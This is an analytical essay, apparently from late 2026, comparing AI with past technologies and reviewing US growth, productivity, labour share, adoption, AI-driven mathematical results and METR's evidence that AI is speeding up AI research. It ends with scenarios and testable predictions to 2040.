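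Jumps worth a century of progress occurred in 11 of 16 trends for a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, but in none of the six trends that more closely measured what the product was for. Nuclear weapons released so much more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives that the jump was worth about 7,000 years of progress, yet they did not clearly make explosives more cost-effective. Penicillin caused no jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis. Six trends are a small sample, but they suggest caution about inferring a jump in income from a jump in AI test scores.

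Some inventions also changed how fast a trend grew. The number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon afterwards. Book production also jumped, but a forecaster who watched only for sudden jumps would have missed the change in growth rate.

### Distrust of all comparisons

The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks people choose historical comparisons for comfort. His October 2026 essay *Against historic normalization* describes how people who feel uncertain turn to history and settle on a story with a reassuring end. They compare the present with fascism, which was defeated, or with the nuclear arms race, which governments managed. They mention the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, more readily than Hiroshima. They risk underestimating how new their situation is.

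This is a fair warning about how people pick cases, and it applies to Makrehchi's list of shocks that societies absorbed. But some comparisons in the debate about AI, such as those to the fate of the horse or the Aztecs, are frightening rather than consoling. People who fear AI may pick such cases just as selectively.

Tooze also uses history well when he objects to the Manhattan Project comparison. He argues that greed and risky finance drive AI development, whereas ascetic scientists built the bomb, and he cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Pausing AI development might crash it, because investors have bet so much on AI. If he is right, governments would find AI harder to stop than the bomb. This prediction rests on a critical difference between the two cases, which is what people applying Bartha's test look for.

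The economist Tyler Cowen went further in a March 2023 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, saying that nobody had any real idea what the printing press would change when it was new, and that nobody can predict AI's longer-term effects either. He therefore argued against confident predictions of catastrophe and in favour of going ahead with AI.

Cowen is surely right that many of printing's effects could not have been foreseen. No one in 1450 could have predicted from a press in Mainz that western Christianity would split within a century. More direct effects were easier to foresee: anyone who compared the press with a scribe could have predicted more and cheaper books, and book prices in England did fall steeply. Forecasts of AI probably also become less reliable as the effects become less direct, so a prediction that legal documents will get cheaper deserves more trust than one about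 democracy in 2100.

Cowen's practical conclusion does not follow from his premise. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that not knowing what AI will do is no reason to assume it will be fine. If history is useless as a guide, then the fact that people have always adapted to new technology is no reassurance. Cowen's own argument also relies on the history of printing.

Forecasters who reject historical comparisons still need another basis for their predictions. They could use an economic model, but economists use past data to estimate its parameters, such as how hard new ideas are to find or how easily machines replace workers. They could rely on intuition, but it did little better than chance in Green and Armstrong's experiments. Tooze writes in *what times are these* that no one knows how AI will affect the economy, but that trillion-dollar bets on it are already driving markets. Anyone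 who keeps the old growth rate in a budget or pension plan is also implicitly comparing AI to electricity and the computer.

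## What AI has done to the trends so far

By late 2026, AI was solving famous mathematical problems faster than people ever had, yet US economic output was growing at close to its usual pace. Forecasters who expect a steady trend cite the growth figures, while those who expect an acceleration cite the mathematics. Both groups could keep finding evidence for their view for several more years.

### Growth and productivity

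The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, mostly because of investment and consumer spending, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is how much it would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace, so output rose by about 1.1 percent in the quarter itself. Single quarters are a poor guide to the trend, since annual rates in 2025 were 0.1 percent in the first quarter, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

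Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the same quarter, the highest rate since 2020 and up from a first estimate of 3.6 percent. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, puts growth over the whole year at only 2.4 percent. Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than the 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 and close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

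In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (May 2026), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey argued that even the headline figures, which put productivity growth at 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, were overstated. He cited a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder when business is good, which put growth at 0.2 percent.

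The comparison has two flaws. First, the 1.8 percent is one quarter's growth at an annual rate, while the 0.2 percent covers a full year. *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (Fleming, 2026) reports that headline productivity grew by 2.5 percent over that same year. Second, Frey calls the adjusted series labour productivity, but it measures total factor productivity, which leaves out any gain from giving workers more equipment.

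The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* makes a fairer comparison possible. These are average figures for the four quarters to mid-2026:

| Source of growth in output per hour | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More equipment per hour worked, and more skilled workers | 0.9 |
| Running people and machines harder | 1.5 |
| Everything else, including better technology | −0.4 |
| **Total** | **2.0** |

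Frey's 0.2 percent has therefore become −0.4 percent, although American technology presumably did not get worse. Economists calculate the adjusted measure by subtracting their estimates of the other sources of growth, so any error in those estimates ends up in it. The measure also falls while firms reorganise around AI, as the productivity J-curve predicts.

Longer periods are more informative. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, compares the years since 2023 with the computer boom and the slow period that followed it. The last column is the difference between the first two:

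| Period | Output per hour, growth per year | Adjusted total factor productivity | Equipment, skills and harder use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.3 points |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 points |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 1.8 points |

Most productivity growth during the computer boom came from better technology and methods, but since 2023 most of it has come from investment and from using people and machines more intensively. Li also finds little sign that AI has raised productivity growth in the industries that use it most. Of these, professional services contribute more to productivity growth than they did before the pandemic, but information, finance and education do not.

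It also took economists years to recognise the computer boom. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate whether the economy is in a period of fast or slow productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57 percent chance of a fast period based on labour productivity, but only 21 percent based on total factor productivity. With data only up to 1997, the model produced a similar disagreement, even though the computer boom had already begun. This is a good reason not to dismiss AI because of the lower total factor productivity figures, but a single precedent is only weak evidence that a boom is coming.

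### Pay and profits

The view that past gains depended on human labour has implications for who receives the output. In the third quarter of 2026, workers in American nonfarm businesses received 52.7 percent of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Over the year, their real hourly pay rose by 0.7 percent, less than a third as fast as their productivity. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7 percent.

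These figures fit the view, but AI cannot be the main reason for them. Labour's share has been falling since around 2000, long before AI could do much office work. Real pay is still rising, and unemployment was 4.1 percent in July. Employers added only about 44,000 jobs a month in the six months to July, but Li thinks the supply of workers slowed along with demand.

### Adoption and investment

Americans took up AI chatbots faster than they took up computers or the internet. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40 percent of working-age adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. About 20 percent were using the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and about 20 percent had a personal computer three years after IBM's first model. Electricity spread even more slowly, reaching only about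 a third of American homes by 1920, 38 years after the first commercial power stations opened.

This comparison favors AI because people can open a chatbot on a phone they already own, whereas a household that wanted electricity in 1900 needed someone to lay a cable. The comparison also depends on the starting date, since ChatGPT arrived nearly 70 years after AI research began (San Francisco Fed, 2026). AI in 2026 is where electricity was in 1886 if we count from ChatGPT, but if we count from the first research, AI has already had more time than electricity took to reach most factories.

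Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, thinks people are adopting AI in "the most normal way imaginable". In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk he published on his blog How to Think About Technology, he describes adoption as a social process. Some people experiment because of the hype, and these early adopters show others what is possible. Everyone else waits until a tool is clearly useful and easy to explain. People keep what works for them and stop using the rest. Vinsel says we already know that the AI tools are useful for historical research.

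His argument is about how adoption happens rather than how fast, so it is compatible with the survey figures. It is mainly about people who choose their own tools. When managers impose AI on their staff, he regards the managers as the adopters. If managers can hand whole jobs to AI, it could spread through an office without most people there finding it useful.

Nathan Lambert, who builds language models, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026) and expects it to take about 50 years to spread. He contrasts it with earlier industrial revolutions, which gave ordinary people cheap clothes, indoor plumbing and sewing machines. He probably makes those revolutions sound too quick, since British workers waited decades for clear gains. But he is right that most people can't easily notice a new theorem or a better coding tool. He also thinks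 AI will soon be as fundamental as electricity to knowledge work, which is roughly half of the American economy.

Investment has moved faster than everyday use. *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) credits AI investment and consumer spending for that quarter's growth. Building a data centre adds to GDP immediately, so a building boom raises growth even if nobody ever makes good use of the computers. Imported equipment does not have this effect. If a company buys a billion dollars' worth of foreign chips, investment and imports both rise by a billion and cancel out in GDP.

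According to Li's table, investment, skills and harder use together now add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, compared with 1.3 points during the computer boom of the 1990s. This rough comparison is consistent with AI investment on at least the scale of the computer boom, though some of the difference comes from harder use.

### Mathematics and the length of tasks

The clearest break in any long-running series is in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis from early December, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. That is a rate of 64 a year, sixteen times the previous record of four. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous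 problem of all.

One release in October accounts for a large part of the wave. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 percent. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, which are often easier to find than general proofs. Each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing time, so the entire collection may have cost less than $400,000.

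The number of famous problems solved cannot keep rising at this rate, because 68 of the top 100 remain unsolved, and at the recent pace they would run out in about 13 months. After that, the best measure may be how quickly mathematicians and AI systems pose new problems worth solving.

None of this has had much effect on the economy. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. He expects some of the ideas to become valuable once people understand them and apply them elsewhere, which is how mathematics has usually become useful. AI could shorten that wait by also applying the ideas.

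A second trend that has changed is the length of the tasks that AI can do, which is now growing faster. The research group METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to METR (2026), this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier rate. The time horizon of the best public models has risen from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

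The exact lengths are uncertain because few people will take a 20-hour test. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. The new set also has more open-ended tasks, at which the models did worse. METR asked the models to design tests for future AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody has an automatic way to judge whether a research question is good.

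### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Kremer's feedback between people and ideas could return if AI improves AI. The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose main findings Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the abilities of Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up, and METR found no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

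To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. AI, rather than extra computing power, must also be a plausible cause of the speedup. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that METR's findings show Anthropic has already met it.

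AI could roughly double the pace of research even if it had few good ideas of its own. METR's staff found that models had few good ideas when asked to design tests. Suppose engineering takes 60 percent of the time on a research project, and AI does it five times as fast. The project then takes 52 percent as long as before, which nearly doubles the pace of research, although people still have all the ideas. Even instant engineering would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. We might therefore expect a twofold speed-up from AI that is excellent at engineering but poor at invention. The speed-up becomes a runaway process only if AI also takes over the work that fills the remaining 40 percent of the time.

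### How long the views will be hard to tell apart

Frey has an explanation for why AI's abilities have outrun its economic effects. He calls it the "verification tax":

*net time saved = time saved on the draft − time spent checking it*

In one large study, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers by about 14 percent, because their tasks were standardised and the answers were easy to judge. Experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their own projects when they used the AI tools of early 2025, partly because they had to review and correct the results. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to explain a court filing after the opposing lawyers found invented citations in it.

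The programming result is out of date because the tools have improved so much since. But the principle helps explain why mathematics changed first. OpenAI's release included complete computer-checked proofs for 42 percent of the problems, and a computer can check such a proof at almost no cost. Most of the economy has no similar check; a patient, for example, cannot run a program to find out whether a diagnosis is right.

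People who expect an acceleration have a different explanation for the ordinary growth figures, which is that AI is still too small a part of the economy. Suppose AI-run industries account for 0.5 percent of spending and grow by 50 percent a year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. What happens next depends on prices:

| Year | Growth if AI's share of spending rises with its output | Growth if falling prices keep the share at 0.5% |
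|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| 8 | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 11.2% | 2.2% |

For the first three years, the difference is too small to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations, but by year eight it is obvious. A starting share ten times smaller would delay this timeline by about six years. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore no evidence against explosive growth in the 2030s, but if growth is still ordinary in 2035, it will be much harder to argue that it is too early to tell.

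### Three scenarios and an objection

Anthropic published three scenarios for American growth, and the latest figures are closest to the lowest scenario. Nonfarm business output grew 2.6 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

| Scenario | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | 29 |
| Substantial | 5.4% | 13 |
| Extreme | 15.4% | 5 |

The extreme scenario also has 12 percent unemployment. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey forecast 4 percent growth if AI becomes highly capable, which is between the first two scenarios. They answered before March 2026, so before most of the mathematical results and METR's assessment of Anthropic. Repeating the survey would show whether such news changes economists' views about growth or only their views about AI.

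Coyle thinks such scenarios focus on what AI can supply when they should start with what people will want. In her article for the Bennett School of Public Policy, she notes that electricity generation is only about 2 percent of British GDP and printing 0.5 percent, though the economy could not function without either. Between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, the working time needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second, and light became so cheap that it stopped mattering much to growth. She expects the same to happen to AI, with spending moving towards human relationships and handmade things.

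If Coyle is right, falling prices will keep AI's share of spending small, and growth will stay near 2 percent however much AI produces. Historical evidence supports her argument for technologies that do one kind of thing, but it is less clear that the argument applies to a technology that might also do the work people move into next. She understates how extreme the top scenario is when she compares it to China's rise. China grew by about 10 percent a year over its best quarter-century, which made its economy 11 times as large. At the scenario's 15.4 percent, it would have become 36 times as large.

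### What to watch, and by when

The thresholds below are matters of judgment, but each view should make some outcomes more likely than others:

| View | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One transition outweighs all others | By 2040, AI has not clearly changed the path of income, life expectancy or the other long-run measures | By 2040, several of them are improving at many times their 20th-century pace |
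| AI will extend a steady trend | American GDP per person grows by 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year from 2026 to 2032, although most firms rely on AI | It grows by more than 4 percent a year over any five years ending by 2032 |
| AI will start another acceleration | AI invents leading training methods without help by 2028, and American growth passes 10 percent by 2035 | AI does nearly all AI research by 2030, but growth is still below 3 percent in 2037 |
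| Past gains depended on human labour | Real hourly pay falls for three years in a row before 2032 while productivity rises | Real pay keeps up with productivity until 2035, although AI can do most office work |

The test of the steady trend averages growth over five years because growth varies so much. If annual growth typically varies by 2 percentage points, a five-year average is uncertain by about 0.9 points, so an average of 4 percent would be hard to attribute to chance. As in Moll's bet, growth should be measured from the previous peak.

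The next official productivity figures, due on 4 February 2027, will resolve very little. Adjusted total factor productivity will be more useful after a few more years of data. If AI is repeating the computer boom, that measure should be growing by about 2 percent a year before the end of the decade. The pace of research at Anthropic is an earlier sign. If METR finds at the end of 2027 that progress is still twice as fast as it used to be, AI has given research a one-time boost, but if progress is four times as fast, AI has probably begun to speed up its own development in a feedback loop.
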